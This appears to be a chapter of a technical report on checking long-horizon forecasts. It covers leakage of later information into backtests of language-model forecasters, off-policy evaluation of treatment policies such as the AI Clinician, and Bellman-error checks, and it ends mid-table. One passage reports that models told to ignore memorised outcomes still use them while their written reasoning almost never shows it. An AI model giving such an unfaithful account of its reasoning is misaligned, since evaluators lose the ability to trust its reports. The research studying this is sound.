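Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports can give away their answers, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Simple classifiers answered over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

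Other questions are missing from the dataset. If a company shuts down early in 2025, journalists stop writing about it, and a question about its revenue that autumn is unlikely to be included. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked that question, and the right answer was zero. Suppose 20 of 100 companies close and the other 80 each earn 10 million. An estimator that predicts 10 million for every company has no error on the survivors, but the average over all 100 is 8 million, so its estimates are 25% too high on average. This bias grows with the horizon. If 4% of companies close each year, about 18% are missing after five years and 56% after twenty.

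### Search results from after the date

Many forecasting systems search the web, and testers often rely on the search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of filtering on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They asked for pages from before each question opened and had a language model grade the results.

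| Share of questions with at least one page that… | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| contained strong evidence from after the date | 71% | 81% |
| directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since publication. For example, a missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023. Other old articles had links to current news in the margin, and some pages had the wrong date. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 revealed an answer because it mentioned no war.

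Leakage was more common for older dates. On Google, 46% of pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. This is a problem for long-horizon backtests, which need old dates.

A language model's Brier score was 0.24 when it was given pages without leaked information about the outcome, about what it would get by answering 50% every time. Its score improved to 0.11 when the pages contained strong or direct evidence of the outcome. The 93 questions in this comparison were selected because the search had revealed their answers, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller.

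Even a page that has never changed can leak information about later events through its position in search results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "wuhan", with a date limit of December 2018, in which the city's virology institute featured prominently. The paper suggests that today's search engines rank old pages by what became important later.

A second filter helps remove information from after the forecast date. In *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a separate model inspects each search result, without seeing the question, and discards any that contain such information. In an audit, 1.37% of the remaining results still leaked. A forecaster in this setup can receive up to 20 results per question, so if leaks occurred independently, as many as 24% of forecasts could include at least one. A filter can also remove too much. If an article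 originally pointed to the wrong outcome and was later corrected, discarding it can keep the forecaster from seeing evidence that would have misled people at the time.

Frozen archives are safer than live search. Chandak and colleagues used monthly news snapshots and retrieved only articles published at least a month before each question resolved.

### Outcomes the model has memorised

A language model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date at which its training data ends. Ma and colleagues admit a question only if

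model's cutoff ≤ as-of date < resolution date

This rule is sensible, but it makes long horizons almost impossible to test. If a model's cutoff is December 2025 and the test takes place in December 2026, no forecast can cover more than a year. Published cutoffs are also only approximate, so *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends adding a buffer of a few months or using the model's release date instead.

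Telling a model to ignore what it knows only partly corrects for its knowledge of how older questions resolved. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction with nine models and 477 questions. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions that had resolved before their knowledge cutoffs than on later ones. The instruction removed only 48% of this difference. Over 98% of the models' written reasoning avoided any mention of later events, so the absence of such mentions is poor evidence that a forecast was unaffected by knowledge of those events.

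The 48% figure compares different questions from different periods, which may not be equally hard. Stronger evidence comes from two models that answered the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff of January 2025, had a Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, which has a cutoff of September 2024. On questions too recent for either model to have seen the outcomes, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

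### Why a before-and-after comparison proves nothing

The standard check for memorised outcomes compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on questions that resolved after. If the model does much better on those from before the cutoff, the tester suspects leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran a similar check on five leading models using only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd's forecasts.

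A model legitimately has more information about the period around its training cutoff. For example, opinion polls in training data that ends in December are much more useful for predicting an election in February than one the following November. Zhang and Stadie call this *recency*. Recency and leakage both depend on the distance from the cutoff, so a difference in scores could come from either or both.

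They prove that no amount of such data can. Let g be the time from the cutoff to a question's resolution, so that g is negative for outcomes before the cutoff, and let x describe the question's difficulty. The average Brier score m is then

m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g)

Here m₀ is the score the model would get from legitimate knowledge alone and L is the improvement due to leakage. L is zero after the cutoff and at least zero before it. The tester wants the *inflation* B, which is the average of L before the cutoff, but observes only m. Any m₀ between m and 1, the worst possible Brier score, fits the data equally well. B could therefore be anything in the range

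0 ≤ B ≤ average of (1 − m) before the cutoff

If the average score before the cutoff is 0.15, the inflation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85. The top of this range is unrealistic, since it requires a model that would always be certain and always wrong without memorised outcomes. If we assume that the model without memorised outcomes would do no worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25, the range is still 0 to 0.10. The model's apparent skill could therefore be entirely real or entirely memorised, and adding more questions would not narrow the range.

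Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is clean either. The model's legitimate knowledge may be worse for the older questions, and leakage may raise its scores on them enough to hide the gap.

### A little memory goes a long way

To work out where leakage matters most, Zhang and Stadie assume that memory pulls a forecast part of the way toward the true outcome Y:

P = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × Y

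The weight w is 0 if the model remembers nothing and 1 if it remembers the outcome perfectly. The pull shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − w, so the Brier score falls from its honest value b₀ to (1 − w)²b₀. The improvement is

b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ × w(2 − w)

Suppose the honest forecast for an event was 40% and the event happened, so b₀ is 0.36. Giving the remembered outcome a weight of w = 0.5 raises the forecast to 70% and lowers the score to 0.09. That drop is 75% of the maximum improvement. With w = 0.3, it would be 51%.

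The formula also implies that leakage matters most for surprising outcomes. If the honest forecast gave the actual outcome a 90% probability, b₀ is 0.01 and perfect memory can improve the score by only 0.01. Leakage probably affects long-range questions more than short-range ones, because honest forecasts made decades ahead tend to have larger errors.

### Two ways to measure the inflation

Measuring the inflation requires some information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources.

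A *known cutoff* gives one way to measure leakage. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually with time, whereas memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden worsening of the score there measures the leakage just before it. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It does not measure leakage on outcomes from ten years earlier unless the tester extrapolates the leak-free trend after the cutoff back that far. The jump can also be too small, because little text about the last events before the cutoff will have reached the training data.

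The other is a *clean control*, a second model that has not seen the outcomes. Suppose the audited model's Brier score rises from 0.14 on questions before its cutoff to 0.20 on questions after it, while the control's rises from 0.19 to 0.21 on the same questions. The control worsens by 0.02 without any leakage, so the tester attributes the other 0.04 of the audited model's 0.06 rise to leakage and corrects its pre-cutoff score from 0.14 to 0.18.

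This method, known as difference-in-differences, can use a control weaker than the audited model, as long as the control's legitimate knowledge fades at the same rate. When Zhang and Stadie replaced a carefully matched control with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, an estimate that had not been significantly above zero rose to 0.055.

They tested the methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a language model on the same 95 million tokens of text, including invented news reports related to 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's reports stated the outcomes. The number of reports per question varied at random from 0 to 64.

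With no reports, the copies scored about the same (a difference of −0.003). One report per question improved the score of the copy with the leaks by about 0.01, and 64 reports improved it by 0.063. The improvement was much larger on hard questions, as the formula predicts, at 0.128 for the hardest fifth compared with 0.010 for the easiest. But the formula overestimated the effect on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of the leaked reports.

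The cutoff method found a jump of 0.052 at the right date in the copy with the leaks, and no significant jump in the other. The true inflation averaged only 0.024 per question, so the method detected the leak but overestimated it, at about twice its actual size. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the model learned to lean toward "no", which hurt its scores after the cutoff and enlarged the jump.

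Zhang and Stadie found one clear signal among commercial models. GPT-5.5's scores jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) relative to forecasts that older models had made in real time. This jump is slightly larger than the one produced by planting 64 reports per question, but only 60 questions came from before the cutoff. In a second comparison, with other companies' models, GPT-5.5's jump was smaller and not significant. Three other leading models also showed no significant jump in that comparison, though it could have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11.

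### Making a model respect the date

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) presents TimeSPEC, a method that aims to prevent leakage. It breaks a model's reasoning into separate claims and checks when each became public. It discards claims that became public after the as-of date, searches for replacements, and bases the final forecast only on claims that pass the check. Across three models, this cut the leaked share of the reasoning behind the forecasts by 83–89% compared with date-filtered search alone.

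*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains the model itself to avoid citing later information. The model writes several answers to each question. If any of them cites later information, each answer gets a reward of exp(−0.5n), where n is its number of leaked claims, so a clean answer earns 1 and an answer with one leak earns 0.61. Training rewards accuracy only when every answer in the group is clean.

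The table compares the methods on the model Qwen3.5-35B. The tasks were to rank five companies by their stock returns over six months, to predict basketball players' salaries (after training on other sports), and to predict court decisions. Each cell gives the share of claims that leaked, followed by a performance score from 0 to 1.

| Method | Shares | Salaries | Court decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
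| Instruction to respect the date | 12.7%, 0.690 | 11.9%, 0.558 | 2.1%, 0.675 |
| Date-filtered search | 6.8%, 0.603 | 3.7%, 0.778 | 4.0%, 0.890 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.5%, 0.590 | 0.7%, 0.656 | 0.8%, 0.811 |
| TEMPO | 2.4%, 0.630 | 1.7%, 0.631 | 0.6%, 0.741 |

TimeSPEC leaks less than TEMPO on two of the three tasks, but TEMPO needs no searching or checking after training. Both measure leakage by the claims a model writes down, and Li and colleagues' results show that memory can affect a forecast without appearing in those claims.

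The share-ranking task gives some reason to suspect hidden memory. It covers December 2019 to June 2020, when the pandemic moved markets in ways nobody could have predicted on 1 December. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and the unmodified model scored 0.497 on recent cases it could not have memorised. TEMPO's 0.630 might reflect real skill, as the paper argues, but hidden memory would produce the same score. Zhang, Chen and Stadie themselves say that TimeSPEC blocks leaked knowledge without removing it.

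### Models trained only on old text

A model cannot have memorized events that were never in its training data. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models from scratch with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, then used them to rate whether 61,290 news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. When each headline was rated by a model whose cutoff came before it, a rise of one standard deviation in the rating predicted a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.330, so hindsight made the ratings look about 17% more predictive.

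These models each have only 1.3 billion parameters and took about 2,000 hours of processor time to train. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of its own date-limited models as a conservative lower bound. A poor result from such a model could mean either that the future was hard to predict or that the model was weak.

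Yearly cutoffs since 2013 still allow horizons of only about a decade, but other projects go back much further. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), the Ranke-4B models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, and compares it with Talkie-1930, a larger model with a 1930 cutoff.

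| | TypewriterLM | Talkie-1930 | Modern model (Qwen3-4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.24 billion | 13 billion | 4 billion |
| Correctly recalled events before the cutoff | 6.2% | 34.5% | – |
| Correctly recalled events after the cutoff | 0.1% | 0.0% | – |
| Easy school science questions | 43.3% | 55.8% | 77.4% |

The recall rows use the versions trained to follow instructions, and the science scores use the base versions. The leakage figures are less reassuring than they look, because a model that recalls only 6.2% of what it should know will also fail to recall most of what it should not know. Under a looser standard that did not require the right year, leakage was 0.6% for TypewriterLM and 0.9% for Talkie-1930. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a periodical that the library had catalogued under the year of its first issue.

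Nobody has yet shown how well such models forecast over decades. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured how improbable descriptions of later events were under their model. Improbability rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. But a description can be improbable because it contains unfamiliar words such as "transistor", so this doesn't measure forecasting accuracy.

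A backtest of a 1913 model may show whether a forecasting method works over fifty years, but it doesn't test the estimator a decision-maker wants to rely on today, which is a different and much more capable model.

### What a clean backtest still lacks

Even with every leak removed, the amount of available history would still limit backtesting. A model with a 1913 cutoff can answer thousands of questions about the next fifty years, but these provide few independent tests, for the reasons given in the section on calibration. Adding models with later cutoffs, up to 1946, helps less than it seems to, because the periods they forecast overlap.

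A backtest also has only one history to score against. Suppose one estimator in 1950 put the risk of nuclear war by 2000 at 5% and another put it at 40%. There was no nuclear war, so their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.16, and the first looks far better. But if the true risk was 40%, there was still a 60% chance of no nuclear war.

When many questions depend on one event, a reckless forecaster can score very well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes someone in 2023 who considers the next US presidential election a coin toss, but picks a winner and answers every question about 2025 as if that result were certain. This forecaster has a 50% chance of beating everyone who gave honest probabilities. If testers try many estimators on the same history and keep the top scorer, they may well choose one like this (see the section on optimisation pressure).

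The people who build an estimator know the history too. A designer working after 2020 is more likely to include a measure of pandemic risk, so the estimator will do better in a backtest that covers 2020, even if all its data are properly dated. The tester can reduce this advantage by using obscure episodes the designers never studied, but cannot remove it for well-known events like the pandemic.

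Nor do the records of a road built in 1990 contain any traffic figures for the railway that the ministry could have built instead.

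## Using records of actions chosen by a different policy

Records are more useful when people in similar situations made different choices. We can then use what followed each choice to estimate the value of a policy that would have made some of those choices more often and others less often. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*. We call the policy that produced the records the *old policy*, and the one we want to value the *new policy*.

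### Reweighting the records

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to records in which people happened to act as the new policy would. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, set out the basic version:

w_i = product over all steps t of π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

estimated value = (1/N) Σ w_i G_i

π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s, G_i is the return in record i, and N is the number of records.

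Suppose that each year for two years, a job centre gives each unemployed person either training or help with applications. Staff chose training 25% of the time, and a proposed policy would choose it 75% of the time. Each year of training multiplies a record's weight by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each year of help multiplies it by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3.

| Year 1, year 2 | People | In work five years later | Weight | Weighted number in work |
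|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, training | 10 | 8 | 9 | 72 |
| Training, help | 30 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Help, training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Help, help | 90 | 36 | 1/9 | 4 |
| All | 160 | 77 | | 109 |

Under the old policy, 48% of people found work. The estimate for the new one is 109/160, or 68%.

Two thirds of that estimate comes from ten people. The *effective sample size* measures this kind of dependence:

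effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Here it is 29, so the 160 records are worth about as much as 29 records of the new policy in action.

### Why long records defeat the method

The average weight is 1 however long the records are, but the average squared weight (the second moment) grows by a factor with each step. The effective sample size is roughly the number of records divided by the second moment. Suppose staff choose between two actions by tossing a coin, and the new policy would choose one of them 72% of the time. This modest change multiplies the second moment by about 1.2 per step.

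| Steps | Second moment | Records needed for an effective sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 620 |
| 20 | 38 | 3,800 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 910,000 |
| 100 | 83 million | 8.3 billion |

After 100 steps, a typical record, with 50 of each action, has a weight of about 1/70,000. The average weight is still 1 because a few records have very large weights, but a sample of ordinary size will probably miss them. If it does, and returns are positive, the estimate will usually be far too low.

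*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed returns but introduces some bias, and it cannot supply the missing records.

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, divided the same patients' intensive-care records into steps of one, two, four or eight hours. With eight-hour steps, the effective sample size reached more than 350 for some policies. With one-hour steps, which make each record a longer sequence, it reached at most about 80. Estimated survival was close to 100% for the policies with the smallest effective samples and fell as the samples grew. One policy had an estimated survival rate of 96.9%, compared with 94.1% for the doctors, but its effective sample was only 2.2 patients. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate will therefore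 tend to favor one with very little evidence behind it, so Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size when choosing.

One refinement weights each reward only by the actions that came before it. This makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) instead weights each visit to a state by how often the new policy would bring people there relative to the old one. This avoids the long product, but the ratios are hard to estimate without knowing how actions lead from one state to another. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that neither refinement always reduces the variance, although under some conditions they make it grow polynomially rather than exponentially with the horizon.

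### Fitted Q-evaluation

Another approach avoids weights altogether and works backward from the end of the records:

1. For the last step, fit a function that predicts the reward from the state and action.
2. For the step before, take the reward that followed and add the last-step prediction for what the new policy would do in the next state.
3. Fit a function that predicts this sum from the earlier state and action.
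4. Repeat back to the first step, then average the predictions for the new policy's first actions.

In the job centre, 80% of those who trained in both years found work, compared with 50% of those who trained only in the first. Weighting these rates by the new policy's mix of second-year actions gives 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 50 = 72.5% after a first year of training. The same calculation gives 55% after a first year of help. The estimate for the whole policy is therefore 0.75 × 72.5 + 0.25 × 55, or about 68% again.

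The two methods agree in this example because four averages describe it completely. But a patient's state may include dozens of measurements, so the fitted function has to make estimates for combinations of measurements that appear in no record.

This works only if the true value function is among the functions that the regression can produce, a condition called *realizability*. The standard guarantees also require *Bellman completeness*, which means that the regression can represent the expected sum that step 2 produces from any of these functions. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Zanette, 2023) explains why this is hard to achieve. A more flexible regression reduces the misfit in ordinary prediction, but here it also creates new sums to represent, so it can make the problem worse.

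Being nearly complete may not be enough either. In *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Golowich and Moitra (2024) study learners that choose a policy from records covering only some policies well. The value lost can grow with the square root of the misfit, so a misfit of 0.01 can reduce value by an amount on the order of 0.1. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this in general.

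### Doubly robust estimates

A *doubly robust* estimate starts from fitted values and uses importance weights only to correct their errors. For each record, the tester works backward from the last step:

D_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × [r_t + γD_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

Q̂ is the fitted value of an action, V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the new policy's actions, r_t is the reward that follows the action, and ρ_t is the ratio of probabilities for that one step. D is zero after the record ends. The estimate is the average of D at the first step over all records.

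Take someone at the job centre who trained twice and found work, which counts as a reward of 1. Suppose the fitted model gives 0.60 at the start and 0.65 for training in the first year. For the second year, it gives 0.70 on average and 0.75 for training again. Without discounting:

D₂ = 0.70 + 3 × (1 − 0.75) = 1.45

D₁ = 0.60 + 3 × (1.45 − 0.65) = 3.0

Ordinary importance sampling would count this person as 9, so a good model makes the estimate much less dependent on a few people.

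The estimate is right on average if either the action probabilities or the fitted values are correct, as long as the records cover the new policy's actions and include everything that affected both the choice of action and the outcome. It can fail if the probabilities and fitted values are both somewhat wrong. The correction multiplies ratios along the record, as importance sampling does, so over a long horizon it can be just as unstable unless the fitted values leave little error to correct.

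### When no method can work

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that in some cases no method can avoid these problems, even when the value function is simple and the records look ideal.

A small version of the construction has 20 steps. Eight numbers, called features, describe each situation and action, and the value of every policy is a weighted sum of them. The records contain each feature on its own equally often. They would be excellent data for a one-step prediction.

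At every step, however, the records omit one situation, which has four of the features at half strength. If each of the four alone is worth v, the missing situation is worth ½ × 4v = 2v, so an error shared by the four estimates doubles. One of the actions in each recorded situation leads to the missing situation at the next step, so the doubled error passes into the estimates one step earlier, where it doubles again. Over 20 steps, the error grows by a factor of about a million.

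Now suppose the final rewards in the recorded situations are +1 or −1, with an average of either zero or about one in a million. The policy starts in the missing situation, and its value is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The records are otherwise identical, so the only way to distinguish the cases is to measure that average, which takes on the order of 4²⁰, or a trillion, observations. With d features and H steps, the number of observations grows like (d/2)^H.

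The records in this construction pass the usual test of covering every feature. The construction is artificial, though, and one could reasonably object that a policy shouldn't start somewhere the records never go. Wang and colleagues also prove an exponential bound for records that come from following one policy, but under a weaker assumption about which value functions are linear.

### Conditions that make the problem manageable

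Wang and colleagues identify two ways to avoid this problem. The first is *low distribution shift*, meaning that the features the new policy would meet one step ahead resemble those in the records. A tester can estimate this from the records, since they show which states came next. The resemblance has to be close because the bound on the squared error grows by a constant factor at each step. A factor of 1.2 would compound to about 80 million after a hundred steps.

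The other is completeness, which a tester can only partly check. If a more flexible regression predicts the sums in fitted Q-evaluation much better, completeness has probably failed. A good fit doesn't prove completeness, because completeness concerns every function the regression could produce and may fail in states the records rarely contain.

Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2026), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, found a third way, which needs neither. It requires that:

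- the records are complete histories, all produced by one policy whose action probabilities are known;
- the value function of every policy that acts on the current state alone is a weighted sum of known features;
- no policy would reach any combination of state and action more than C times as often as the old policy did.

The number of histories needed is then about C⁵H⁷d³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the horizon and ε is the permitted error. Doubling the horizon multiplies this number by 128, whereas it would square a number that grew exponentially with the horizon.

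Full histories help because completeness tends to fail in states where the choice of action hardly affects the value. In these states, two actions may have the same features even though they lead to different rewards and next states. The method skips these states by following the recorded history through them and adding up the real rewards. The states to skip aren't known in advance, so the method tries many possible sets and keeps one for which skipping appears to change the new policy's value very little.

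This is an important theoretical result but not yet a practical test. With 20 steps, eight features, C = 2 and a permitted error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 20, the formula gives about 20 trillion histories. Fewer might suffice, but Tkachuk and colleagues know of no computationally efficient way to run the method.

The conditions are also hard to verify. Software can log the probability of each action it chooses, but doctors do not record theirs. The other two conditions concern policies that nobody has followed, so the records cannot confirm them. C itself may also grow exponentially with the number of steps. If every history leads to a different state and staff choose between two actions by coin toss, each 20-step history occurs about once in a million. Some policy would produce that history every time, so C is about a million.

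### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a treatment policy on intensive-care records. They estimated that the policy's choices were reliably better than the doctors'. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations.

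Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to a strange result in the original paper, where a policy of never giving either treatment also scored better than the doctors in most of 500 repetitions. Importance sampling gives no weight to patients whose doctors acted differently from the policy under test. If a very ill patient died despite treatment, the death counted against the doctors but hardly affected the no-treatment policy's score.

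Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version of the system. It advised no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the score for never treating reflected only the healthiest patients, but argued that their own policy did not benefit in this way because it recommended higher vasopressor doses than doctors gave on average. They also objected that the critics had used a different model, a small part of the data and a single hand-picked patient, and stressed that the system was not ready for clinical use.

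The reply's objections to the reproduction are fair, but its defence of the estimate is weaker. A policy can get a higher estimate without withholding drugs, as long as it disagrees with the doctors about the patients most likely to die. The reply also reports that in 513 of 750 patient states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action. That may be enough to judge a single decision, but if doctors agree with a policy 5% of the time at each of four decisions, only about six histories in a million match it at all four.

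Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already measured this problem with a similar policy and the same hospital database. On average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had histories that matched the learned policy. These patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy of always choosing doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

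They also found that low mortality among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations is poor evidence that the policy is good, because policies that recommended random doses or no treatment produced the same pattern. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. Most of the dose levels a policy could recommend were small, so the patients whose doses matched were mostly the less ill ones.

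These criticisms show that the records contained too little evidence to establish that the AI Clinician was better than the doctors, but they do not show that it was worse.

### Checks to demand

The tester should first check overlap, meaning how often the recorded actions matched the new policy's choices, both in each kind of situation and through whole histories. Where they never matched, any estimate of the new policy's value is an extrapolation. Gottesman and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating only policies that stay close to existing practice.

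The effective sample size should be reported with a description of the people in the sample. If the policy being evaluated is never to treat, many untreated patients could have similar weights, making the effective sample size large even though almost nobody in the sample was seriously ill. An evaluator can detect this by checking whether the average weight is close to 1 and whether the reweighted patients were about as ill on arrival as the whole group.

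Different methods should also give similar estimates. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, a model of the patients produced a value of about 70 for the learned policy, on a scale where 50 already meant that nobody died. Importance sampling gave lower, more believable values. A doubly robust estimate showed an advantage for the learned policy, but this disappeared with a weighted estimate that did not rely on the model.

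Agreement means less when the methods share ingredients. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reports that a successor to the AI Clinician beat the doctors on three estimates, but two of them used the same fitted value function. (The section on simulators covers comparisons of such methods against known true values.)

None of these checks detects causes missing from the records. Suppose training has no effect on employment, but staff give it to 80% of motivated people and only 20% of the rest, and nobody records motivation. If the two groups are equally large, and 70% of motivated people and 30% of the rest find work, then 62% of trained people find work. Importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust method would all predict that 62% of people would find work if everyone were trained. The true figure is 50%. The effective sample size would not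 reveal the error, because half of the records match the policy.

A *sensitivity analysis* estimates how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to remove the new policy's advantage. People who know how the decisions were made must then judge whether such a cause is plausible. Long horizons make this harder. Suppose doctors choose an action half the time in the records, but an unrecorded sign of illness moves the true probability anywhere between 40% and 60%. The correct weight for one matching step is then between 1.67 and 2.5. The weights multiply across steps, so after ten steps the largest possible weight is about 58 times the smallest.

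Such causes are the norm in medicine. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons that the records only partly capture. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of steroid treatment, lists several causes that its data may miss, including how doctors controlled the source of the infection, which antimicrobial drugs they chose and their clinical judgement. It therefore presents its learned policy as a source of hypotheses to test in trials.

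## Checking each estimate against the estimate one step later

The methods in the previous section need complete histories or sound assumptions about the states between the first and last steps. A tester who has only single steps (a state, the reward that followed and the next state) can still check whether a long-horizon estimate is self-consistent.

### From the return to a one-step test

The return from one point in time contains the return from the next:

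G_t = R_{t+1} + γ(R_{t+2} + γR_{t+3} + …) = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}

The value of a state is its expected return, so taking expectations on both sides gives the *Bellman equation*:

v(s) = E[R + γv(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the expectation covers everything that can happen in one step under the policy. The robot's values in the first section came from solving two such equations. To test an estimate V, put it on both sides and take the difference, which is the Bellman error:

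ε(s) = V(s) − E[R + γV(s′)]

If V is correct, its Bellman error is zero in every state. The reverse also holds, so one-step data is enough to check whether V is correct at every horizon.

Suppose a ferry spends one year in good condition, one year worn and one year in dock for repairs, and then repeats the cycle. The table gives its yearly benefit in millions, its true value at γ = 0.9, and two estimates.

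| | Good | Worn | In dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit this year | 4.8 | 3.7 | 0 |
| True value | 30 | 28 | 27 |
| Estimate A | 33 | 31 | 30 |
| Bellman error of A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Estimate B | 31 | 27 | 28 |
| Bellman error of B | 1.9 | −1.9 | 0.1 |

For estimate A in good condition, the Bellman error is 33 − (4.8 + 0.9 × 31) = 0.3. The average size of the Bellman error is 0.3 for A and 1.3 for B, so a tester who chose the estimate with the smaller Bellman error would choose A, even though A is wrong by 3 in every state and B by only 1.

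### Why a small error is weak evidence

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, explain this result by writing the Bellman error in terms of the value error, Δ(s) = V(s) − v(s):

ε(s) = Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s′)]

The Bellman error is least sensitive to a bias that all states share, which is a common fault in long-horizon estimates. If the estimates for this year and next year are too high by similar amounts, the two errors nearly cancel, whereas they add up if one estimate is too high and the other too low.

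Applying the same equation to the next state, and the one after that, gives the value error as a sum of Bellman errors:

Δ(s) = E[ε(s₀) + γε(s₁) + γ²ε(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s

If the Bellman error is ε at every step, the value error is ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε at γ = 0.9, 100ε at γ = 0.99 and 1,000ε at γ = 0.999. Bellman errors of opposite sign can cancel, as estimate B's mostly do. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the average size of the Bellman error is 1 over the states the policy visits, the average value error at γ = 0.99 can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

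Comparing the Bellman error with the estimate can mislead a tester, so the reward per step is a better yardstick. Suppose every step earns 1 and γ is 0.99, so the true value is 100. An estimate of 200 has a Bellman error of 1. That error is only 0.5% of the estimate, but it is 100% of the reward per step, which matches how far the estimate is above the true value.

As with the bus routes earlier, a bias that all the actions share doesn't change their order. But the bias can differ between actions that lead to different futures, such as building a road and building a railway. If the estimate is 10 too high in every state that follows building the road and 10 too low in every state that follows building the railway, the Bellman errors are only 0.1 and −0.1 at γ = 0.99, even though the comparison between the road and the railway is wrong by 20.

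Missing steps break the link between the two errors altogether. If the records contain no ferry in dock, an estimator can value that state at 37 instead of 27, a worn ferry at 37 and a good one at 38.1. Both recorded states then have a Bellman error of exactly zero, although the worn ferry's value is too high by 9 and the good one's by 8.1. (A later section returns to estimates of this kind.)

### Estimators with lower Bellman error and worse values

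Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters by estimating the values of expert policies for five simulated robots. The simulators and the policies involve no chance, so a single step gives the exact Bellman error. They compared two methods. *Bellman residual minimisation* adjusts the estimates on both sides of the equation to minimise the squared difference. Fitted Q-evaluation, described in the previous section, adjusts only the earlier estimate and holds the later one fixed.

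The training records came from the expert policy or noisy versions of it. At a noise level of 0.1, the policy took a completely random action 10% of the time and slightly altered its other actions. Each cell below gives the mean squared Bellman error, followed by the value error as a share of the average true value.

| Method and noise level | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
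| Residual minimisation, none | 0.96, 3% | 0.17, 8% | <0.01, <1% | 2.54, 16% | 1.11, 6% |
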